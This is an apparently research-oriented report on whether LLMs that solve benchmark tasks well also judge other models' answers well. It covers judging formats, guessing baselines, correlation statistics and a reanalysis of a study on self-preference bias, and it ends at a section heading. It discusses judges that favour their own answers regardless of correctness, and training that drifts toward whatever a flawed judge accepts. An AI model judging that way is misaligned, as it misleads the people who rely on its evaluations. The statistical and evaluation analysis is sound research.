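# Does a language model's accuracy at a task predict how well it judges other models' answers?

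## What is measured when a model solves a task and when it judges an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions, and developers also use them to grade other language models' answers. Researchers call a model in this role a judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of LLM judges as benchmarking, reward modelling (where the judge's verdicts steer the training of another model), self-refinement and the oversight of AI systems. According to *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), people often choose a judge by its own scores on question-answering benchmarks or its place on a leaderboard. That choice assumes that a model good at answering is also good at grading.

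*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. One task is to find f(2) if f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. A model has to substitute 2 for x and calculate 4 × 8 − 9 × 2 − 14, which is 32 − 18 − 14, or 0. It gets the point if it writes 0, and its task accuracy is the share of questions it gets right across a benchmark.

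Suppose the same model receives two answers from other models. One is 0. The other has a sign error, 32 − 18 + 14, and comes to 28. The judge should accept the 0 and reject the 28. Its judging accuracy is the share of its verdicts that agree with the known correctness of the answers. It could redo the sum and compare, which is the only method here that is plainly the same skill as solving. It could also read through the working until it finds the wrong sign, or go by how confident and tidy each answer looks, which will sometimes work too.

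### How a benchmark fixes what is correct

Both accuracies need an independent record of which answers are right, and the usual benchmarks supply it in different ways.

- Maths: GSM8K, a set of word problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced, and MATH500, 500 problems from the harder MATH collection. A program matches the model's final answer against a stored one, and has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.
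- Knowledge: MMLU, exam questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 college-level questions with up to ten. The program only has to compare letters.
- Code: MBPP+, short programming problems. The program runs the model's code on a set of tests, and the code counts as correct if it passes.

None of these records is perfect. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *JudgeBench* that automatic checkers marked some correct solutions wrong because of minor formatting, which would penalize a judge for recognizing those solutions as correct. They therefore had a model re-check every answer and discarded the cases where it disagreed with the checker.

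In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gives 25% and 10%. Picking the odd one out of a list is closer to judging an answer than to writing one, so accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks may already include some of the judging skill it is supposed to predict.

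### Judging formats and what guessing scores in each

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to a question and says which is better, often with the option of a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version with two kinds of tie, both good and both bad. To test judgments of correctness, researchers use only discordant pairs, in which exactly one answer is correct, because no other pair has a right verdict.

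A judge's verdict often depends on the order in which it sees the two answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, and the other judges they tried were less consistent. Chen and colleagues and Tan and colleagues therefore show every pair in both orders. The judge scores if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time, and contradictory verdicts earn nothing. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the score for random guessing, which is right for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer in both orders. A judge that guesses anew for each order gets both right only a quarter of the time, and one that always prefers the first answer scores zero. PandaLM, a small model trained specifically as a judge, scored 13% on Tan and colleagues' benchmark, but under this rule a judge can score that low without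 preferring wrong answers.

In pointwise judging, the judge labels a single answer correct or incorrect, or scores it, for instance out of ten. Lin and colleagues preferred this format because picking the better answer in a pairwise comparison mixes the ability to judge with the ability to choose from a list. The baseline in pointwise judging depends on how many of the answers are correct. If 70% are, a judge that labels every answer "correct" scores 70%.

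| Task | Way of guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Solving, MMLU | Random option | 25% |
| Solving, MMLU-Pro (ten options) | Random option | 10% |
| Solving, maths or code | Any | Close to 0% |
| Pairwise, discordant pair, one order | Coin toss | 50% |
| Pairwise, discordant pair, both orders | New coin toss for each order | 25% |
| Pairwise, discordant pair, both orders | Always the first answer | 0% |
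| Pointwise, 70% of answers right | Coin toss | 50% |
| Pointwise, 70% of answers right | Always "correct" | 70% |

There are several ways to correct a judge's score for guessing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the score of the best constant verdict, so when one answer in ten is wrong, a judge must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π, which is (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement between the judge and the truth and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given the share of answers the judge calls correct and the share that are correct. Perfect agreement gives 1. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that always says "correct" has Pₒ = 0.70 and Pₑ = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so its π is about −0.18, which is a fair score because the judge adds no information. Lin and colleagues report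 F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 does not correct for guessing, since accepting every answer in the same set gives 82%.

A judge may also get a reference answer to compare against. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge may not have reliable knowledge. Given the reference "f(2) = 0", for example, a judge can reject the answer 28 without solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference a reference makes on answers to the hardest level of MATH. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with one. So a weak solver can grade maths almost perfectly when it has a reference, and the assumption behind picking judges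 from a leaderboard matters mainly when no trusted reference exists. A judge can also write its own reference, but the quality of that reference depends on how well the judge solves the task.

The last choice is whether the judge writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers by two weak models to ten maths questions, in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it used a chain of thought, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding still matters because GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged when asked them separately, so the answers it was judging had misled it.

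### Two opposed expectations

The MT-bench question has a follow-up, which is to find x such that f(x) = 0. Solving it requires finding the root of a cubic, while checking the answer "x = 2" takes only one substitution, the same calculation as before. Checking is easier than solving here, so a model too weak to find the root could still grade other models' answers.

Many researchers expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one across a wide range of tasks. A precedent in computer science is the P-versus-NP question, which concerns problems whose solutions can be checked quickly but for which no fast method of finding them is known in many cases. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning, where a solver must discover a whole chain of deductions but a checker only has to test each step of an existing one. *Why is Your Language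 Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that learning to verify does not require learning to generate. A model can learn to score correct solutions above incorrect ones while its probability of writing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny probability can stay tiny.

Facts seem to follow the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same order on share prices and basketball scores, and reached reliable recall earlier on the better-covered data sets. However, when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Recognising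 an answer is easier than recalling it, but apparently also more prone to error, with models accepting answers they should reject.

The opposite view is that judging an answer without a reference requires solving the question, so models that are better at solving should also be better at judging. To tell that 0 is right for f(2), a judge has to do the sum, or at least follow someone else's closely enough to have done it. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this premise. They sampled several GPT-4o answers to each hard question in a set and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that struggles to answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

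Chandak and colleagues work out when the ability to solve a task should imply the ability to judge answers to it, and vice versa. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a perfect solver is also a perfect judge, because it can solve the question and compare answers. But a perfect judge isn't necessarily a perfect solver, because it might have to check exponentially many candidates to find the correct one. It follows that strong solvers can judge such questions well, but not that weak solvers judge them badly. Even the first conclusion no longer follows when a question has many correct answers, as is common with code and proofs. A programmer who has written one working function still has to work out whether someone else's quite different function also works, and can't settle this by comparing the two line by line.

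Training experiments provide some evidence against a tight link between solving and judging. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve better did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its own answers, even on the same task. Training only on verification did improve solving. A small Qwen model trained that way scored 65.6% on MATH500, 6 points higher than when trained on solving. Both results concern models checking their own answers and may not carry over to judging other models' answers.

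### Level and correlation

The expectation that models judge better than they solve is separate from the expectation that better solvers are better judges, although the two are often presented as competing. The first can be tested on one model by comparing its judging accuracy with its task accuracy. Testing the second requires measuring the correlation between the two accuracies across many models. If every model's judging accuracy were exactly 20 points below its task accuracy, all of them would judge worse than they solve, but the correlation would be perfect.

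JudgeBench reports something similar. Tan and colleagues had four models from 2024 each solve the questions and judge pairs of GPT-4o's answers to them. These are the percentages for maths (56 questions) and code (42).

| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Code, solving | Code, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
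| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

On code, all four models judge worse than they solve, but they rank in the same order on both. They all judge better than they solve on maths, where the rankings differ. Llama is the best solver but the second-best judge, and GPT-4o moves from third to first. (The 63.3 is probably a misprint, since no whole number of 56 questions gives it. The 67.9 printed under reasoning does fit, and Llama is the top solver either way.) Four models and a few dozen questions are too few to establish a correlation. The instructions also told the judges to write their own answer first, which ties judging to solving more closely than asking only for a verdict would. But the table does show that models can judge worse than they solve even when the better solvers among them are the better judges.

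Comparing a model's solving score with its judging score needs care, because a model that cannot do a maths problem gets roughly nothing for solving it but can still gain points by guessing as a judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark on very hard maths, models check the individual steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they verify correctly is consistently higher than the share they got right when solving. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both, so the gap shows that the models do better than blanket approval, not that checking is easier than solving. Chandak and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a judge gets credit for a question only if it accepts the right option and rejects every wrong one. By this rule, verifying was about as hard as solving on MMLU-Pro and MATH, and smaller models were worse at verifying.

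Which quantity matters depends on what the judge is for. Picking the top solver on a leaderboard as a judge is sensible if solving and judging accuracy are strongly correlated. Even the best available judge may be poor, though, and this matters most when the judge provides a reward signal, because training will push the answering model towards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. Whether checking is easier than solving matters most for oversight, because the answering model may be stronger than any judge that people trust. Tan and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging here. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters scored 41% on JudgeBench as an ordinary judge, while a model of the same family and size specially trained to score answers reached 62%, ahead of GPT-4o's 57%.

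In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that the field adopted several assumptions before testing them properly, including that language models are capable evaluators. Existing tests disagree about how strongly a model's ability to solve tasks correlates with its ability to judge answers. Tan and colleagues call the two "highly correlated", and Chen and colleagues find a strong link on maths, knowledge and code. Lin and colleagues, who look at single questions as well as whole benchmarks, find a weak link.

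## How the correlation between solving and judging is computed

Chen and colleagues disagree with Lin and colleagues partly because the two groups count different things as one data point. On Chen and colleagues' graphs, each point is a model, with its task accuracy on one axis and its judging accuracy on the other, so eleven judges give eleven points. Lin and colleagues draw similar graphs, but they base their finding of a weak link on a separate calculation for each judge. In that calculation, each point is one answer to a question and has two yes/no values: whether the judge solved the question itself, and whether its verdict on the answer was right.

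These calculations have different uses. Someone choosing a judge from a leaderboard wants to know whether models that solve more questions also judge better. If they already have a judge and are deciding which of its verdicts to trust, they need to know whether it judges better on the questions it can solve.

### Why the two can disagree

Here are six invented judges with 200 questions each (the correlations are own arithmetic).

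| Judge | Solved | Right verdicts, solved questions | Right verdicts, failed questions | Judging accuracy | Correlation within the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 105 of 140 | 45 of 60 | 75% | 0 |
| C | 90% | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0 |
| D | 50% | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% | 0.35 |
| E | 70% | 126 of 140 | 34 of 60 | 80% | 0.38 |
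| F | 90% | 144 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 75% | 0.35 |

Across judges A, B and C, the correlation between solving and judging is perfect, because judging accuracy rises by 15 points for every 20-point rise in task accuracy. Yet each judge assesses answers as accurately on questions it failed as on questions it solved. Real models would show this pattern if the stronger ones were better at everything, including following other models' reasoning, but knowing the answer to a particular question didn't help them judge answers to it.

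Models D, E and F show the opposite pattern. Each judges clearly better on the questions it solved, but the correlation across the three models is zero because the best and worst solvers have the same judging accuracy.

Pooling all 600 verdicts by A, B and C gives a correlation of 0.10, which doesn't measure how solving and judging are related across judges or across questions. Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. Assuming that it also holds for individual cases is called the ecological fallacy. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual cases do, because averaging cancels out much of the noise in single cases. The same data can therefore give a correlation of 0.8 across models and 0.2 within a judge.

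### Pearson's r and Spearman's rank correlation

The usual measure is Pearson's r. If xᵢ is the task accuracy of model i, yᵢ its judging accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large and positive when models that are above average at solving are also above average at judging. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that the square of r is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. Chen and colleagues report r = 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, so task accuracy accounts for about 63%, 50% and 81% of the variance in judging accuracy.

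Pearson's r does not measure how much judging accuracy rises with solving accuracy. Three judges that solve 50%, 70% and 90% of the questions and judge 74%, 75% and 76% of the answers correctly have an r of 1, just like A, B and C, but the best solver judges only two percentage points better than the worst. A study that reports r should also report the slope of the fitted line.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Rank them by task accuracy and again by judging accuracy, and call the difference between model i's two ranks dᵢ. With n models and no ties,

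ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

This is the more direct measure for choosing a judge from a leaderboard, because it shows whether higher-ranked models also judge better.

The two measures differ for Tan and colleagues' four judges, according to this report's own calculations from the percentages in the previous section's table. On code, the judges rank in the same order for solving and judging, so Spearman's ρ is 1. Pearson's r is only 0.79, mainly because Gemini 1.5 Pro judges much worse than a straight line through the others would predict. On maths, ρ is 0.4 and r is between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on how one corrects the apparent misprint in Llama's score. Spearman's measure also has a weakness, because it treats a gap of half a point between two models the same as a gap of twenty, even though the order of several models with nearly equal scores is mostly luck.

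### Partial correlation

For a single judge, Pearson's r is computed from variables that are either 0 or 1, and statisticians usually call it φ (phi) in that case. Lin and colleagues define three such variables for each judged answer. G is 1 if the judge solved the question, J is 1 if its verdict was right, and A is 1 if the answer it judged was right.

They include A because it can make G and J look related even when the judge is not using its knowledge. Questions that are easy for the judge tend to be easy for the answering model too, so G and A are correlated. J and A are also correlated, because judges tend to accept answers and so do well when the answer is right. Every judge that Lin and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points.

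In a made-up example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question.

| | Judge solved the question | Judge failed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 567 of 630 verdicts right (90%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Answer is wrong | 24 of 120 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| All answers | 591 of 750 (79%) | 99 of 250 (40%) |

In the bottom row, this judge is twice as accurate on questions it can solve, and the correlation between G and J is 0.37. Each of the two rows above shows no difference in accuracy. The whole effect in the bottom row arises because the answers it judged were right far more often on the questions it solved.

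The partial correlation removes the linear influence of A from both of the other variables:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

In the example, r(G,A) is 0.53 and r(J,A) is 0.69. Their product is 0.37, the same as r(G,J). The partial correlation controlling for A is therefore zero, as it should be for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what it can solve.

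When the third variable is yes/no, the formula compares solved and failed questions separately among right answers and among wrong answers, then combines the two comparisons into one number. For example, a judge given the same 1,000 questions might accept every right answer and reject wrong answers on exactly the questions it solved. Solving and judging then correspond perfectly among wrong answers, but there is no correlation to measure among right answers because every verdict is correct. The partial correlation is 0.73, which does not show that the judge's knowledge matters only for catching errors, so it is better to also report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

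Researchers could use the same formula across models to remove the influence of general strength. Lin and colleagues ask whether the positive trend across their eleven models reflects knowledge of the task or just the fact that stronger models do better at most things. Chen and colleagues' judging accuracies suggest that general strength plays a large part. Accuracy at judging maths correlates at 0.91 with accuracy at judging code and at 0.83 with accuracy at judging MMLU (calculated for this report). These correlations are about as high as those between judging and solving the same benchmark, so it isn't clear that being good at maths in particular makes a model a good judge of maths. A useful test would be whether accuracy at solving maths problems predicts accuracy at judging maths better than accuracy at solving code problems does.

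### How much eleven models can show

A correlation from eleven models is an estimate, and a different eleven would have given a different value. The usual way to get a margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The 95% interval for a correlation r is computed from its Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because values of r bunch up near 1, while z has an approximately normal distribution. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For eleven models that is 1/√8, or 0.354, so the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.693, to each side of z. For r = 0.795, z is 1.085 and its interval runs from 0.392 to 1.778. Converting the two ends back to correlations gives an interval from 0.37 to 0.94.

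The table below shows intervals calculated for this report from Chen and colleagues' three values. The last column repeats the calculation as if there were only six models, for a reason explained below the table.

| Benchmark | r | 95% interval, 11 models | 95% interval, as if 6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.795 | 0.37 to 0.94 | −0.05 to 0.98 |
| MMLU | 0.708 | 0.19 to 0.92 | −0.24 to 0.97 |
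| MBPP+ | 0.899 | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.99 |

With eleven models, all three intervals exclude zero, so a positive correlation is likely on each benchmark. Its strength is much less certain, particularly on MMLU, where the data are consistent with anything from a weak correlation to a very strong one. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that the correlation is stronger for code than for knowledge.

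With eleven models, the interval around an r below 0.60 includes zero. For the four judges in Tan and colleagues' code test, the interval around 0.79 runs from about −0.71 to above 0.99, so we can learn almost nothing from that value. Fisher's approximation is also rough with so few points. With fifty models and an r of 0.8, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88.

Fisher's formula assumes that the pairs of values are independent of each other and come from the same bivariate normal distribution, as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* states. Chen and colleagues' data do not meet the assumption of independence, because their judges come from only three families: five Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. Models from one family usually share much of their training data and methods, so a fifth Qwen model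 adds less information than a first model from a new developer would. Two of the Llama models each have 70 billion parameters and differ only in version. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* also uses Fisher's formula, while noting that genetic evaluations do not meet its assumption of independence.

The intervals computed from eleven models are therefore probably too narrow, but nobody knows by how much. If the eleven were equivalent to six independent models, which is only a guess, the correlation on MBPP+ would still be clearly positive, but those on MATH500 and MMLU could be zero. If they were equivalent to only three, one per family, the formula would divide by zero and give no interval.

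For a correlation within one judge, n is the number of questions, which is usually much larger than the number of judges. An r of 0.2 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.38 with 100 questions, and 0.15 to 0.25 with 1,400. These intervals come from Fisher's formula, which is only approximate for yes/no data. The points also may not be independent. Lin and colleagues have three models answer each question, so 100 questions give 300 verdicts, but all three verdicts on a question are paired with the same result for whether the judge solved it, so they don't provide three times as much evidence as one verdict.

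### Benchmarks that are too easy

The correlation r also depends on how much the models differ in task accuracy. Suppose each extra point of task accuracy adds half a point of judging accuracy, and other factors, such as how a model responds to the instructions, add variation in judging accuracy with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The table shows how r changes when only the spread of task accuracy changes (own arithmetic).

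| Standard deviation of task accuracy | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.80 |
| 10 points | 0.55 |
| 5 points | 0.32 |

The benefit of being a better solver is identical in all three rows. The correlation falls because the differences in task accuracy shrink while the other influences on judging accuracy stay the same size. Statisticians call this range restriction. It happens on saturated benchmarks, which most of the tested models solve almost completely. If all the models score between 93% and 98%, the differences in task accuracy are too small to explain much of the variation in judging accuracy.

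Chance makes this worse, because a model whose true accuracy is 95% will score more than about two points above or below that on roughly a third of 100-question samples. Much of the apparent difference among models that all score in the nineties is therefore luck, and there is no reason to expect that luck to correlate with how well they judge.

A single model that is far weaker than the rest can create a positive correlation by itself. In Tan and colleagues' maths results, r is over 0.5 across four models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro solved only 37.5% of the questions, while the other three solved about 60% or more. Without Gemini, r is between −0.3 and −0.5, though three models are too few to establish a negative correlation.

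Chen and colleagues' judges range from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, which affects how to interpret their values of r. A wide range is right for testing whether there is any link. But a developer choosing between the top two or three models on a leaderboard faces a much narrower range, and r may be far lower among those models than among all eleven judges.

Saturation also affects correlations within a judge, which can't be computed unless the judge failed some questions. Lin and colleagues left GSM8K out of one of their closer comparisons because the strongest judges had failed too few questions. On one variant of GSM8K, Mistral Medium 3 solved every question in the sample. G was therefore always 1, which makes r zero divided by zero, or undefined. They print the result as 0.0000 and explain that it comes from the perfect score, but a reader who sees only the table could easily mistake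 it for evidence of no correlation.

### Two artefacts of yes/no data

F1, the score that Lin and colleagues use for judging, depends heavily on p, the share of the judged answers that are right. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), so the same behaviour scores 0.89 when 80% of the answers are right and 0.33 when 20% are right (own arithmetic).

F1's dependence on p is harmless when researchers compare several judges on the same answers, since p is the same for all of them. It becomes a problem when they compare one judge's F1 on questions it solved and questions it failed. The solved questions are easier on average, so the answers to them are right more often, which raises F1 even for a judge that never reads the answers.

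F1 can also hide differences between judges on the same set, including whether they catch errors, which is a judge's main purpose in many uses. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. One judge accepts all 100. Another rejects all 20 wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. Both have an F1 of 0.89, although the second has the higher judging accuracy (84% against 80%) and is the only one that catches any errors.

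The other artefact limits how high a correlation between two yes/no variables can go. Imagine a judge that solves 95 of 100 questions and gives the right verdict on 80. It has 20 wrong verdicts and only 5 failed questions, so at least 15 of the wrong verdicts must fall on questions it solved. The strongest possible link is one where all 5 failed questions are among the 20 it misjudged:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
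|---|---|---|
| Solved | 80 | 15 |
| Failed | 0 | 5 |

Even then, the correlation is only 0.46. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) shows that the correlation between two binary outcomes can reach 1 only when their rates are equal. If p is the higher rate and q the lower, the maximum is √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]. For a model that judges with 80% accuracy, the maximum is 1 on a benchmark where it solves 80% of the questions, 0.61 where it solves 60%, and 0.20 where it solves 99% (own arithmetic).

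The usual labels for the size of a correlation don't account for this limit. Lin and colleagues, for example, call values below 0.3 weak. Suppose the judge above gives correct verdicts on 78 of the 95 questions it solved and 2 of the 5 it failed. The correlation is 0.23, which counts as weak. But the judge is right on 82% of the questions it solved and 40% of those it failed, which most people would call a large difference.

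One common remedy is to divide the correlation by its maximum, which here gives 0.23/0.46, or 0.5. Olivier and Bell note that researchers urge caution with this measure when the two rates are far apart, as they are on saturated benchmarks. They prefer the other common remedy, the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling. It divides the odds of a right verdict on solved questions (78 to 17) by the odds on failed ones (2 to 3), which gives about 6.9. Olivier and Bell suggest treating 3 as large when a study has no better standard of its own. With only five failed questions, though, the odds ratio is very imprecise, and a different formula would not fix that. One more right verdict on those five questions would lower the ratio to about 3 if the total number of right verdicts stayed at 80.

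A partial correlation is computed from three correlations between yes/no variables, each with its own maximum, so a low value can mean either that solving and judging are nearly unrelated or that the judge solves almost everything and still makes a fair number of bad judgments. Comparing partial correlations between an easy benchmark and a hard one, or between a strong judge and a weak one, is risky for the same reason.

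### What a sound study reports

- Whether each data point is a model or a judged answer, and how many there are. For models, also how many families they come from, with an interval for r that allows for this.
- The task accuracy and judging accuracy of every model as numbers. Chen and colleagues print judging accuracy in tables but show task accuracy only on a graph, so readers can't calculate Spearman's ρ exactly or check what happens when one model is left out.
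- The range of task accuracy, the slope as well as r, and a separate result for the strongest models if the aim is to choose among them.
- The share of judged answers that are right, and the score that a judge would get by accepting everything.
- For each judge, the number of right and wrong verdicts on questions it solved and failed, separately for right and wrong answers. These eight counts are enough to calculate every within-judge measure described here.

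## Experiments in which the judge compares its own answer with another model's

Chen and colleagues studied self-preference, the tendency of a judge to choose its own answer over another model's. Earlier studies had found that larger, more capable models do this more, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether this is a bias or whether the stronger models' answers are better. One of the two answers in every comparison is therefore the judge's own, which makes the resulting correlations between solving and judging (0.795, 0.708 and 0.899) hard to interpret.

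### The set-up

The eleven judges were five Qwen2.5 models (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B), four Llama 3 models (3.2-3B, 3.1-8B, 3.1-70B and 3.3-70B) and two Gemma-2 models (9B and 27B). Each judge answered MATH500, 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions, and MBPP+. Seven other models answered the same questions: three very small ones (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5), Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Each judge then compared its own answer with each of the other seven models' answers, with no names attached.

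Every judge had the same seven opponents, so a difference between two judges can't come from one having easier opponents. This was an improvement on earlier studies of self-preference, in which the opponents often varied from judge to judge.

The judge replied with a single letter (A, B, or T for a tie), so it couldn't reason before choosing, even when comparing two worked maths solutions. Chen and colleagues also tested judges that reasoned first, and these chose their own wrong answers less often. For MATH500 and MMLU, the judge was told to compare the "quality" of the answers, with no mention of correctness, while for MBPP+ it was told to choose the more accurate function. A judge that preferred a clearly written wrong solution to a messy right one was arguably following the maths prompt.

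Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Judging accuracy is then

Accuracy(J) = (1/7) × Σ_G [ (number of discordant pairs on which J chose the correct answer) / (number of discordant pairs between J and G) ]

where J is the judge and the sum runs over the seven answering models G. A tie on a discordant pair counts as an error. The seven pairings have equal weight, however many discordant pairs each one contains.

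| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2 | 79.8 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8 | 51.2 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71.4 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
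| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4 | 78.1 | 76.7 |

Larger models mostly judge better, and Chen and colleagues' graphs show that models with higher task accuracy do too, though the correlations have wide margins of error.

Accuracy mostly rose with model size in this set, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.7% on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same generation and twice the size, scored 73.8%. Gemma-2-9B did better than Gemma-2-27B on code. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters differed by almost 10 points on MMLU, about as much as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B did. Choosing a judge by size alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice in several cases.

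### A judge that always chooses itself

Consider a judge that doesn't read the answers and always picks its own. On a discordant pair it is right whenever it solved the question and the other model didn't. So its judging accuracy is

(questions only the judge solved) / (questions exactly one of the two solved)

which goes up as the judge gets better at solving.

Suppose the other model solves half of the questions, independently of which ones the judge solves. If the judge solves 90 of 100 questions, it will be the only one to solve 45 of them, and the other model will be the only one to solve 5. A judge that always chooses its own answer will then be right on 45 of those 50 questions, or 90%. Judges that solve 70% and 50% of the questions will score 70% and 50% in the same way. The correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy across these three judges is exactly 1, even though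 none of them evaluated the answers.

The real judges do read the answers, since many of them often choose the other model's. But some of the high scores in the table look a lot like those of a judge that always chooses its own answer. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-72B against Mistral-7B on MATH500, where Qwen's judging accuracy was 98.8%. When only Mistral was right, Qwen chose its own answer every time. All of Qwen's correct verdicts were therefore choices of its own answer, and a judge that always chose Qwen's answer would have scored at least as high.

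The published percentages fit the following counts (own arithmetic):

| | Qwen chose itself | Qwen chose Mistral or a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Only Qwen was right | 330 | 1 |
| Only Mistral was right | 3 | 0 |

Qwen was right on 330 of 334 pairs, which is 98.8%. Always choosing itself would have given 331 of 334, or 99.1%.

The same holds for four more of Qwen2.5-72B's seven pairings on MATH500: Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The reported rate at which it chose its own wrong answer over a right one is 100% in each. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, its judging accuracy was 92.4%, while always choosing its own answer would have scored about 98%. In the other two pairings, with GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, it avoided choosing its own wrong answer in about half of the cases. Most of the 92.4% average for Qwen2.5-72B, the best maths judge in the study, therefore comes from pairings in which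 it would have done no worse by always choosing its own answer.

This doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-72B is a bad judge. Three questions are too few to measure how well it recognizes Mistral's correct answers, and a good judge might also choose its own answer in 330 of the 331 cases where only that answer was right. But because Qwen was the one that was right in nearly all the discordant pairs, a good judge and a model that always chooses its own answer would get nearly the same score. A fairer score would average the two rows of the table, so that the cases where only Mistral was right count as much as those where only Qwen was. A model that always chose its own answer would then score 50%, and Qwen2.5-72B would score 49.8% in this pairing.

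Qwen2.5-7B's unexpected lead over Qwen2.5-14B as a judge also depends on the opponent. Over half of it comes from comparisons with Llama-3.2-1B, where the 7B model scored 96.2% and the 14B model 63.0%. The 7B model chose its own answer over Llama's on 53.8% of all questions, and the 14B model did so on 33.6%. Against GPT-4o, where a judge's own answer is less likely to be the correct choice, the 14B model scored higher, at 69.4% to 60.6%. The 7B model may be the better judge of maths, but a stronger tendency to choose its own answers would produce similar results.

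### Against GPT-4o

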